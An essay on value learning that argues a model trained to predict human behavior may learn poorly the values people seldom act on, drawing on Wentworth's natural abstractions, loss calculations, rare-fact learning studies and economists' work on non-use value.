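# Can a model that predicts human behavior learn the values people seldom act on?

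## Why predicting people might teach a model their values, and where the argument has a gap

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that tries to give AI systems an accurate picture of what people want. Researchers have mostly done this by asking people, collecting their ratings or inferring what they want from their choices. A system could also learn human values as a by-product of learning to predict people. People act on what they care about, so a system that predicts their actions well should contain some proxy for what they care about. Whether this happens is a practical question, because large language models learn by predicting text that people wrote.

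The argument has a gap because people care about some things that rarely change what they do, and a model can be wrong about those things and still predict behavior very well.

### Predictors, loss and reward

Here, a predictor is a system trained to assign high probability to whatever comes next in data made up of human actions and writing. A phone keyboard uses a small one to suggest words. Training reduces the prediction loss, which is the average penalty over all observations. The penalty for each observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened, measured in nats. Suppose a predictor gives 90% to a café regular ordering coffee and 10% to her ordering tea. The penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats, if she orders coffee, and about 2.3 nats if she orders tea.

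Models that predict human choices already exist. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen language models on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, following the method of *Centaur* (2024), a much larger model of the same kind. The loss of one of their smaller models, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 0.731 to 0.528 nats per choice, which means that the probability it typically gave to the participant's real choice rose from roughly 48% to 59%. Oh and Gobet write that the models estimate how predictable behavior is but explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice.

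Value learning researchers usually represent what someone values with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. A commuter's reward function might give 10 to arriving on time with a seat, 6 to arriving on time after standing, and 0 to arriving late. Inverse reinforcement learning infers these numbers from a person's actions. If the commuter leaves home twenty minutes early to catch an emptier train, the seat is probably worth twenty minutes to her. A predictor need not contain anything like this table, but the hopeful argument is that it probably will.

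### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a model trained to predict people might learn their values. He began with an extreme predictor, a simulation of every molecule in some group of people. It would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it contains those values. But it contains them only as a human body does, with no separate entry for them in the list of molecules. Wentworth concluded that predictive power alone is not enough to identify human values inside a model. Someone still has to specify the embedding, his word for how the values are represented in the model's internals.

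He then pointed out that the same is true of trees. A molecular simulation of a forest has no entry for "tree" either, but whole classes of neural networks trained only to predict end up with a single neuron, or a simple direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees.

His explanation was that no practical system can pass around the position of every molecule, so it has to use summaries, and some summaries are much better than others. Noise wipes out any effect that the arrangement of a tree's cells might have across the valley, but the presence of the tree still makes a difference there. "Tree" is what Wentworth calls a natural abstraction, a summary of a system that many different learners would arrive at because it is useful for prediction. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), from his yearly series on his research, gives gas in a box as a standard example. Each collision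 between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their speeds. After a short time, only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for predicting the gas, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up using those quantities.

The step from trees to values is weaker, and Wentworth did not claim high confidence in it. He took "human" to be a natural abstraction, like "tree", and supposed that values are one part of the summary of a human, roughly as branching patterns are one part of the summary of a tree. He estimated a 70% chance, roughly, that a broad class of predictors would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

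To get from there to an AI that behaves well, a developer would have to train a second system, with access to the predictor, on data about what people want, which are always an imperfect proxy. Wentworth hoped that the second system would score well by using the predictor's existing representation of values, and that noise in the data would keep it from modeling the data-collection process instead. The data would have to be accurate enough to identify values but too noisy for the system to learn how the developer collected them, and he conceded that no data might meet both conditions. He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the predictor has the simple representation, which makes the chance for the whole path about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

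In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he kept the figure at roughly 10%. He thought the abstraction part would basically work, but he expected training on human feedback to fail because human raters make systematic errors and a capable learner will learn those errors too.

Some evidence supports the middle of the argument. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, published in 2023 by the research organization FAR AI, tests whether language models represent human wellbeing without being fine-tuned on the subject. It reports accuracy comparable with the 74.6% that BERT-large, an older language model, reached after fine-tuning on the whole training set of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. This result supports Wentworth, but it is weak evidence about concerns people seldom express, because pleasure and pain are among the values expressed most often in ordinary writing.

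### What Wentworth took back

Many readers understood Wentworth to mean that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected in a review under *Alignment By Default* that "human values" could mean two different things. It could mean what an ideal philosopher would endorse after long reflection, which Byrnes wrote that he would not recognize if he saw ten examples. Or it could mean whatever people mean by the phrase. A language model can easily learn that, but Byrnes called it a contradictory mess with a lot of performative virtue.

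Wentworth largely agreed, replying that he was fairly confident only about the *inputs* to human values. People care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or (Byrnes's example) the category "head or thumb but not any other body part". He was much less confident about the values themselves, since they vary between cultures far more than opinions about what counts as a tree.

This correction weakens the argument more than it might seem to. A predictor can have an excellent concept of an octopus, or of the twenty-fourth century, but a poor estimate of how much anyone cares about either. Every photograph and biology text about octopuses helps it learn the concept, but far less data helps it estimate how much people care about them.

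The mathematics that Wentworth has worked on since then points in the same direction. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make identical predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables, meaning hidden quantities inside each model. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. The answer is that hers must meet two conditions:

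- Mediation: once the latent variable is known, the observations are independent of each other.
- Redundancy: each observation, taken alone, is enough to determine the latent variable. In the approximate version, little uncertainty about it remains after seeing any one observation.

The temperature of a gas meets both conditions, since any chunk of the gas reveals it and the chunks are otherwise unrelated. The color of a bicycle in a photograph meets the redundancy condition, because any small patch of the bicycle shows it. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either the first observation or the second as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of translating only what can be computed from each observation alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls this a first answer to whether equally predictive models must share their concepts.

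Suppose the observations are weeks in a woman's life, and the latent variable is how much she cares about people who will be born in 2400. People differ a lot in this, and most weeks reveal next to nothing about it, so the redundancy condition fails. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that two predictors that agree on everything she does will also agree on how much she cares, though they might. Larger chunks of data, such as whole decades or whole populations, may come closer to meeting the condition.

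### The gap

The behavioral trace of a value is the difference between the observed data and what the data would be if the same person lacked that value. Its normative weight is how much it ought to count in a decision. Neither determines the other. A preference for one brand of toothpaste leaves a trace every few weeks but deserves almost no weight in any decision. A person may believe all her life that nobody should ruin the climate of the year 3000 and never face a choice that depends on that belief. A seldom-expressed value is one with a small behavioral trace, however important it is morally.

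The argument then runs:

1. Training rewards a predictor for accuracy about a value roughly in proportion to the value's behavioral trace.
2. Some values with great normative weight have a very small behavioral trace.
3. So training may leave a predictor inaccurate about some values with great normative weight.

The first premise comes from the definition of prediction loss, which is an average over observations. A value affects this average only where it shifts the probabilities, so an error that adds one nat of loss on one observation in a million raises the average by a millionth of a nat. Wentworth's claim that any sufficiently good predictor has human values embedded in it can still be true, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently" good. The molecular simulation automatically includes seldom-expressed values, because they are somewhere in the neurons that it simulates.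 A predictor that sees only actions and text has no access to those neurons, and it can come very close to the lowest achievable loss without learning those values.

Three kinds of concern make the second premise plausible. One is concern for people who will live centuries from now. They cannot buy, vote or complain, and few everyday decisions visibly affect them. Another is concern for unfamiliar beings. Most people have dealt with dogs, but hardly any have dealt with octopuses, and nobody has dealt with an alien. The third is concern about unprecedented situations, such as the first use of a powerful technology or a new sort of catastrophe, where there is no past behavior to observe. The premise is partly a moral claim, though, and people can reject it. On a strict revealed-preference view, people value only what their choices show, so a concern that never affects a choice is not a value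 and the gap disappears. That seems too quick, because someone can have a concern without having an opportunity to act on it.

The conclusion includes "may" because of transfer, which is when a model gets an untested case right because it fits the tested ones. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the closest existing statement of the gap in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). He calls it the value generalization problem and thinks that transfer mostly solves it. People care about many more outcomes than their actions can ever demonstrate, so an AI's estimate of someone's values can be right about every outcome that the person's behavior covers and still be wrong about the others. The problem grows with the AI's power. A system that picks the next song needs to know about musical taste, but one that could bring about almost anything needs to know how people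 would feel about almost anything.

His answer is that values hang together. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and nearly everybody values health. In his formula, the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every other outcome *x* that *o* affects,

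where r(*o*) is the intrinsic value of *o*, and Impact(*o*, *x*) is how much *o* changes the expected value that the person gets from *x*. An AI that knows what people want day to day, and knows how the world works, can fill in the whole sum for outcomes that nobody has met. This covers a lot of ground, probably including most catastrophes that would hurt the people whose values are in question. It does not supply r(*o*). If someone minds the extinction of a deep-sea worm for the worm's own sake, her attitudes to health and comfort do not imply it.

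How much transfer to expect from real predictors is an empirical question, and Oh and Gobet have a suggestive result. They compared eight of their models on new participants in familiar experiments, and the scores all fell within 0.028 nats of each other. On eighteen experiments absent from the training data, the models' scores spanned 0.244 nats, almost nine times as wide a range. The larger models did clearly better on the new experiments, so useful transfer does happen. But the similar scores on familiar experiments gave little indication of how much the models would differ elsewhere. All of these experiments used laboratory tasks, such as gambles and memory tests, which are very different from concern for the year 2400.

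### Accuracy, location and action

People discussing this subject often conflate three questions: whether the predictor models a given value accurately, whether anyone can locate that value inside the predictor, and whether an AI built from the predictor would act on that value.

Wentworth's main worry was how to locate human values inside a model and get a system to act on them. He wrote in 2020 that the hard part is pointing to values, not learning them, and that researchers did not know what type of object to look for inside a network. Five years later, *The Plan − 2025 Update* still describes the question of how networks represent the structure of the world as wide open. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that a system that follows human values has to tie its own goals to the concepts people use, and that keeping track of "quoted human concepts" is not enough. A good con artist,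 for example, knows very well what his victim wants but does not aim to provide it.

The gap concerns accuracy, which Wentworth treated as the comparatively safe part. Even if a developer solved the other two problems, by finding the predictor's representation of human values and making an AI act on it faithfully, the AI would also act on the mistakes in that representation.

### Rare, missing and ambiguous evidence

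A predictor can lack good evidence about a value in three ways, which call for different remedies.

People act on some values only rarely. A man might show his concern for a forest once in his life, by leaving money for it in his will. The data can still identify such a value, because unlimited observations of people like him would leave only one possible account of what they value. But training puts too little pressure on the model to learn it. More data, or more emphasis on the rare cases, would help.

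Other values never show up in what a person does. De Font-Reaulx would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Watching him buy groceries for more years would not show how he would react, so a predictor has to infer it from what it has learned about other situations, or from something that he or other people have written.

The remaining condition is that people may express a value only in ways that other motives explain equally well. This is the most awkward condition, because the data can look plentiful. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Sometimes background knowledge settles the question, for instance that Ben hates anchovies, but often nothing does. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview,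 Wentworth says that when people tell him their favorite food is kale salad, he suspects social signaling more than enjoyment. Donations to a fund for future generations raise the same doubt if the donors' friends are always watching.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a small formal example of this condition. The paper is about AI agents, but the logic applies to people too. In the example, two models of an agent imply the same observations, whichever decision the agent takes. But when someone intervenes to fix one variable in the environment, the agent's best decision is 1 under one model and 0 under the other. No amount of earlier observation could have shown which model was right, so the agent's motives can't be identified from the data. Similarly, a model that predicts the donors' behavior is not penalized for attributing every gift to reputation as long as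 the friends keep watching. Another thousand public gifts would not change that, but a few anonymous ones might.

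## How training weighs a value that rarely changes behavior

Suppose a few of the donors do give anonymously. The data then contain a little evidence about the donors' motives. Training pushes a predictor to use that evidence more strongly the more it would lower the average loss, and this reduction is easy to calculate in a simple case.

### The gain from modeling a value

Suppose a woman cares about old forests, but this affects only about one in 10,000 of her choices, such as choosing between two garden tables at the same price, one made of old-growth timber and the other of plantation timber. If she did not care about forests, she would be equally likely to buy either. Because she does, the probability that she buys the plantation table is 0.6.

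Now compare two predictors that agree about everything else she does. One takes her concern into account and gives 0.6 to the plantation table. The other leaves it out and gives 0.5. Write *p* for the true probability and *q* for the probability from the predictor that leaves the concern out. Their average penalties on choices of this kind are:

- with the concern: −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)
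- without it: −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The difference between them is

D(*p*‖*q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra penalty for predicting *q* when the truth is *p*. It is zero only when the two are equal. Here it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 nats.

On all other choices the two predictors have the same loss, so over the whole dataset

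average gain = share of choices affected × D(*p*‖*q*).

For the forest example, that is 0.020 divided by 10,000, or 0.000002 nats per choice. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared on familiar experiments differed by up to 0.028 nats per choice, about 14,000 times as much. Someone comparing predictors by average loss would not notice that one had left out her concern for forests.

The formula also refines the earlier premise that training rewards accuracy roughly in proportion to how much a value affects behavior. The gain is proportional to how often the value matters, but for small shifts it grows with the square of the shift in probability. If her concern moved the probability only to 0.55, modeling it would gain 0.005 nats per affected choice, a quarter as much. So when two values change the same number of decisions overall, the gain is smaller for the one that acts through smaller,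 more frequent shifts. For example, a value that shifts the probability by one percentage point in one choice in 1,000 changes as many decisions as the forest example does, but modeling it gains only a tenth as much.

### How much data is enough

A tiny average gain can still matter statistically if its total over the dataset exceeds what an extra parameter would gain by fitting noise. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it lowers the total loss by more than half the natural logarithm of the number of observations. Developers don't train neural networks with this rule, but it gives a reasonable idea of when the data justify a distinction.

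| Choices observed | Affected choices | Total gain (nats) | Penalty (nats) | Standard error of the estimated probability | Effect in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 20 | 8.1 | 0.016 | 6.3 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | about 2,000 | 10.4 | 0.0016 | 63 |

With a million choices, the rule excludes the concern. The gain exceeds the penalty above about 3.8 million choices, and with a billion it is about 200 times the penalty.

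The last two columns show the same result in standard errors, a more familiar measure. With 100 affected choices, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 0.05, so the true shift of 0.1 is only two standard errors. With 100,000 affected choices, the same shift is 63 standard errors. The two calculations agree because the total gain is roughly half the square of the effect measured in standard errors.

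Many psychology journals would accept an effect of two standard errors. But a predictor selects from a huge number of possible distinctions. If 10,000 of them were irrelevant, about 450 would still reach two standard errors by chance. The penalty is meant to exclude those, but with a million choices it also excludes the real concern.

So more data can cure rarity, at least in principle. The calculation assumes two things, though, and both can fail.

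### Recognizing the affected choices and pooling them

The predictor has to be able to tell which choices the value affects. It can if the record describes the tables' timber. If the record contains only product numbers, the one affected choice looks like the other 9,999, and the best the predictor can do is shift its probability for all of them from 0.5 to 0.50001. The gain depends on the square of the shift, so spreading the effect across every choice cuts the average gain to 0.0000000002 nats, and the predictor would need about 62 billion choices instead of 3.8 million to justify the adjustment.

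The model also has to combine evidence from many people. Someone who leaves a record of 50 choices a day needs 55 years to reach a million, so one lifetime gives about 100 affected choices. A thousand such lives give a billion choices, which is plenty, but pooling them gives only an average. The average rate of refusing old-growth timber would be 0.6 if everyone had a mild concern for forests, or if a fifth of people always refused it and everyone else chose at random. Telling these cases apart requires several affected choices from the same person.

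Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, two machine learning researchers, raise this problem in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning. They point out that most behavioral data are short snapshots of many people, while a learner needs long records of the same people. They compare these snapshots to election polls. If a candidate gains two points after a speech, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Companies such as Facebook and Google have long records, but these mostly cover what people do online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening but leave out the exam.

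### Ninety-nine dull days

Their best-known example concerns a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A predictor that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. One that accounts for the goal could be right every time, but small mistakes about how the task serves the goal can easily reduce its accuracy by more than it gains on day 100.

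The same thing can happen when the score is prediction loss. Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" predictor assigns 99% probability to the boring task every day. Its average loss over the hundred days is 0.056 nats, most of it from the last day. A second predictor that predicts day 100 perfectly, but assigns the boring task only 94% on each of the other days, has an average loss of 0.061 nats. Training would favor the first predictor, even though it is wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans note that it would also predict that the person keeps doing the boring task after a shortcut to the goal becomes available.

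They acknowledge that real behavior has far more detail than their example's "did the boring task". Someone who studies to pass an exam skips the chapters that are not on the syllabus, while someone who simply likes studying probably doesn't. A predictor that represents the person's goal could get many of these details right and score better.

They call this reasonable, but answer with a precedent from language modeling. N-gram models, which look only at the last few words, predicted text better than models built around parse trees. Researchers had expected the opposite, because linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure. But tree structure mattered mainly in uncommon sentences with long or nested dependencies, and getting those right improved the average score only a little.

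That precedent is weaker now that large neural networks far outperform n-gram models. They handle long and nested sentences well, although nobody builds parse trees into them. But learning the uncommon sentences took vastly larger models and vastly more text. This supports the objection for goals that shape what somebody does every day, because those goals affect many choices. It supports the objection much less for the concern for old forests, which leaves no pattern in the other 9,999 choices.

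Their essay also shows how a model with a wrong assumption can fail to learn from the one revealing observation it gets. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One learning algorithm assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the algorithm treats her whole record as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to about where it started. An algorithm that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

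### Models that predict well with loose parameters

Something similar happens in the natural sciences, where physicists call a model "sloppy" if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the rest.

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and circadian rhythms. They calculated how quickly each model's behavior changes as its parameters move away from their published values in different directions. All 17 models were sloppy, and in all but one, the sensitivity varied by a factor of more than a million between the most and least sensitive directions, so the parameters could move over a thousand times as far in the least sensitive direction for the same change in behavior.

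One of the models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its developers had fitted 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The 95% confidence interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made precise predictions about how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. More ordinary data would not have made the parameters precise. When Gutenkunst and colleagues simulated fits with a hundred data points per parameter, most of the models still had many parameters with uncertainties above 100%.

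Training data constrain a value only loosely if people seldom act on it. A value that affects one choice in 10,000 influences the loss one ten-thousandth as much as an equally strong value that affects every choice, so the same data leave the model's estimate of it 100 times as uncertain.

This weakens the reassurance that natural abstractions offer. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) argue in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that simple theories succeed because complicated processes have a low effective dimensionality, meaning that few quantities matter for the outcome. Wentworth's argument about gas in a box relies on much the same fact. But if a few quantities are enough to predict people well, the data contain little information about the others, some of which could be values of great normative importance.

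Gutenkunst's team advised biologists to focus on predictions rather than parameters, unless they had a direct interest in the parameters. Value learning falls under that exception. Loosely known parameters also stop being harmless when the model is used to answer a different question. In one test on the growth-factor model, the team supposed that experimenters had measured 23 of the 24 relevant parameters precisely and knew the last only to within a factor of 1,000, and this was enough to make the prediction useless.

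How tightly a parameter is constrained depends on the data as well as the model. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) notes that a biological model is no longer sloppy if the experiments measure one parameter at a time. The equivalent for values would be to give people choices in which only one thing, such as the forest, is at stake. People seldom face such choices in everyday life, and some concerns don't affect their choices at all.

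### Early studies of rare facts

Nobody has measured how well language models learn seldom-expressed values at different frequencies. Researchers have measured this for facts and skills, which are a useful comparison because models learn them through the same kind of training.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. On a second set of questions, people did best on the ones with few documents, so rare questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions.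 The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents, so the link is probably causal.

A few months later, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn in discrete pieces, which they called quanta. Each is a fact or skill that the network either has or lacks. If a skill is useful on a share *p* of the data, and lowers the loss there from *b* to *a*, learning it lowers the average loss by *p*(*b* − *a*). This is the gain formula again. Networks should then learn skills in order of usefulness, and each skill should need some minimum number of examples. On a toy dataset of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others, networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, and most of them quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

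*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent, that researchers can identify the quanta only after training, and that the quanta often match no skill a person would recognize. The order of learning that the theory predicts seems to hold up better. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that language models learn common tokens (words or pieces of words) early in training and rare ones substantially later.

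### Why more of the same data may not help

Experiments since 2025 show that a model can fail to learn a fact even after seeing it far more often than it statistically needs to. A billion choices may therefore not be enough, even though the table above suggests they are plenty.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of ordinary web text and invented biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters could recall almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Recall began to rise steadily only when the biographies' share passed 30%.

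The paper's explanation is that a model with limited capacity first stores whatever lowers its average loss most for the capacity used. Each biography was less than a millionth of the data, so storing it lowered the average loss less than using the same capacity on web text. Longer training left the proportions the same, so it did not change this comparison, but discarding biographies did. In a larger model trained on 1.28 million biographies, discarding half of them raised recall across the full set from near zero to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often.

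Larger models can also learn rarer facts. In these experiments, a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They trained small networks on 32 tasks of varying frequency and proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and strength. A network too narrow to hold every feature leaves out the rest, even with unlimited data. They also withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of it whenever it reappeared, then lost it as updates from the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks retained what they had learned and kept improving. When the researchers added new tasks to the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters,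 only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

Average loss is a poor indicator of such failures. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained for 100 passes over a set of documents. Its ability to recall facts from them peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed, although its loss never went back up. The best predictor of whether the model learned new facts about a name was how often that name had appeared in its earlier training, and it never learned the new facts about some rare names.

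Collecting more data in the same proportions makes a rare effect easier for a statistician to detect, but a small model may still not learn it. Using a larger model helps, and so does raising the share of rare cases. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes an automated way to adjust that share. While a language model trained on 210 billion tokens, a control program checked every 1,000 steps how well the model had learned some invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared. The inserted texts made up only about one token in 8,000, and by the end the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. But the program needed a test for the facts being taught, so using this method for a value would require someone to know the right answer already.

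### How far current models reach

Today's leading models are thousands of times larger than most models in these experiments and have learned far more, but they still learn common things better than rare ones.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. Model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality among the 16 models in their main analysis. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million publications. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32 publications. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. That figure is an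 extrapolation from observational data, but it is clear that models need to be larger to do equally well on topics with fewer publications.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and found that a model's overall score rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. On the most obscure tier, the best models scored only 22–28%, partly by guessing. Between 2023 and 2026, scores at a given model size did not improve, even though reasoning at the same size improved greatly. Li argues that better training can compress a skill, but a fact that can't be derived from anything else needs its own space.

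Some values, such as concern for a deep-sea worm for its own sake, may rarely change behavior. But values have an advantage over facts because they take up less room in a model. Concern for forests, for example, is roughly one number that applies to every choice about forests, which is much less to store than hundreds of thousands of biographies. It is unknown how these considerations balance out in a real model.

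### What the rest of the data can teach

The most encouraging evidence comes from Marosi and Antal's *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026). They trained models to predict chess moves but removed some or all of the training signal for positions where the king was in check, about 7% of the total. The moves played in these positions still appeared in the game records given to the models, but training did not correct the models' predictions of them.

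One of their comparisons is directly relevant to the gain formula. Keeping a tenth of the in-check moves at full weight had the same effect as keeping all of them at a tenth of the weight. Frequency and weight were interchangeable, so a developer could make up for rarity by giving rare choices more weight, perhaps depending on their stakes.

Even a model with no training signal for check learned a lot about it from ordinary positions. When the player had more than one legal reply, the model's top-ranked legal reply matched the move played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. But it had not learned the rule itself, and gave nearly half its probability to illegal moves that ignored the check. Once the training signal returned, the most advanced models learned the rule with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3–8% counting a short warm-up.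 They learned an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty much more slowly, so ordinary chess had prepared them for the real rule in particular.

Similarly, a model that predicts people's behavior could learn from everyday choices and writing which policies are good for forests, but still be badly wrong about how much people would give up for forests. A modest number of well-chosen examples might then correct this error.

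The examples would have to be of the right kind, though. Marosi and Antal gave one of their models 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can never block with another piece. The probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 in positions with a knight check, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

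## Values that leave no trace in choices: the case of nature people never visit

Given enough data, a predictor can learn a concern that changes one choice in 10,000. Environmental economists have worked for decades on a harder case, in which a concern may not change anyone's purchases at all.

The American economist John Krutilla raised the case of nature people never visit in a 1967 article, "Conservation Reconsidered". *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (Banzhaf, 2017) recounts that economists had until then accepted that people love wild places but considered this outside their subject, which was material welfare. Krutilla argued that many people feel poorer when a species disappears or a developer spoils a unique landscape, and that economists should count this loss when they compare costs and benefits.

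Economists define non-use value, or existence value, as the most a person would pay for an improvement in some part of nature, leaving aside anything she gains by visiting or using it. If someone in Ohio would pay at most $20 to protect an Alaskan bay she will never see, her non-use value for protecting it is $20.

### Why purchases may not reveal it

Larson (1992), in *Can Nonuse Value Be Measured from Observable Behavior?*, gives the formal version of the problem. Write *x* for the amounts of everything a person buys, and *z* for the state of some part of nature that she cannot affect. In the extreme case, her welfare is

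u(*x*, *z*) = v[f(*x*), *z*],

where f(*x*) is what she gets from her purchases and v combines this with the state of nature. Because *z* is outside f, it has no effect on how much coffee she would give up for another loaf of bread. It therefore has no effect on what she buys, and changes in *z* "leave no trace in behavior".

Suppose she spends $100 a month on bread at $5 a loaf and coffee at $10 a bag. Let *z* be 1 if a distant forest is standing and 0 if loggers have cleared it, and let her welfare be

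u = ln(loaves) + ln(bags) + *kz*,

where *k* measures how much she cares about the forest. Someone with this function spends half her money on each good, so she buys ten loaves and five bags. She buys the same amounts whether or not the forest is standing, and whatever *k* is.

But her welfare does depend on *k*. The most she would give up from her $100 to save the forest is 100(1 − e^(−*k*/2)) dollars. This is $0 if *k* is 0, $9.52 if *k* is 0.2, and $39.35 if *k* is 1. Three women with these values of *k* would have identical shopping records, even though one is indifferent to the forest and another would give up more than a third of her budget to save it.

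Purchase data cannot identify *k*, however much of it is collected. In the gain formula, *p* and *q* are equal for every purchase, so a model gains zero nats by getting *k* right. Training a larger model or giving some purchases more weight would not change this.

Purchases can also reveal only part of a value. Hanemann (1993), in *Three Approaches to Defining "Existence" or "Non-Use" Value under Certainty*, considers someone whose purchases do respond to nature. For example, she might take more fishing trips when a river is clean. If she also benefits from the clean river in a way that doesn't affect how she trades one purchase against another, that benefit doesn't change her demand for fishing trips or anything else. A model could predict her fishing trips perfectly and still badly underestimate how much she cares about the river.

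### Weak complementarity

Analysts who estimate nature's value from what people buy usually assume weak complementarity, which the economist Karl-Göran Mäler analyzed in the 1970s. Under this assumption, a person who buys none of a related good, such as trips to a lake, doesn't care what condition the lake is in.

Suppose a trip to a polluted lake costs a woman $20. She takes two trips a year, and would take none if each cost $40. After a cleanup she takes four trips a year, and would take none if each cost $60. If her demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and we ignore the effect of her income on how many trips she takes, her yearly benefit beyond what she pays is ½ × 2 × $20 = $20 from the polluted lake and ½ × 4 × $40 = $80 from the clean one. The cleanup is therefore worth $60 a year to her as a visitor. An analyst who assumes weak complementarity can treat that $60 as the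 cleanup's whole value to her.

The same method gives zero for a neighbor who never visits the lake, clean or polluted, however much he minds the pollution. If an analyst applies it to the forest example, with trips to the forest as the related good, it sets *k* to 0. Larson points out that this zero comes from the assumption, so it isn't evidence that people don't care.

Analysts also can't use behavior to confirm that the assumption is true. Herriges, Kling and Phaneuf (2004), in *What's the use?*, note that even ordinary estimates of what a place is worth to its visitors depend on an untestable assumption about preferences, and that different assumptions can give quite different estimates. *A Revealed Preference Feasibility Condition for Weak Complementarity* shows that behavior can sometimes rule the assumption out but can't confirm it. Neill, in *Implications of a Weaker Form of Complementarity*,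 shows that a weaker assumption can still put an upper limit on what someone would pay when existence value is present.

When purchases are compatible with many answers, the analyst's assumption determines the result. A neural network trained on the same purchases has a similar problem, but nobody has stated its assumption. It might represent the forest as worth nothing to the woman, or as worth $9.52. Either figure would have to come from other data or from a bias in the training method, and the network's accuracy in predicting purchases of bread and coffee would not be evidence for it.

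### Larson's reply

Larson thought that economists should still use behavior to study these values. He objected that the extreme case is very restrictive, because it requires *z* to be separate from everything the person buys. If the state of the forest affects her demand for even one good, such as wildlife magazines, it changes what she has left to spend on other goods, so her other purchases change too.

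Larson also objected that the model leaves out time. People have limited hours as well as limited money, so a value that leaves no trace would have to change neither how they spend their money nor how they use their time. Someone who held such a value would not take the time to answer a survey about it. Larson doubted whether it makes sense to say that a change in nature affects such a person's welfare.

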